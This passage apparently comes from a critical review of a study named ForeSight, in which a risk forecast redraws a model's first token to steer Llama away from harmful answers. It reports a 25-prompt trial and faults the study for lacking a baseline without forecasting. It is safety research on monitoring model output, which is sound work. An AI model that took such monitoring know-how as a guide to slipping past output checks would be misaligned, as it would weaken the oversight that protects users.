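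A forecast could keep harmful text from the user by replacing a bad opening before any of it is shown. *ForeSight* includes a small trial on 25 prompts that Llama had answered harmfully. The program redrew the first token until the predicted risk was low. This succeeded in 21 cases, and the judges rated 17 of the resulting responses safe. But the trial did not compare this method with redrawing without a forecast. If Llama answered those prompts harmfully only half the time, 12 or 13 of 25 new responses would be safe without any forecast.
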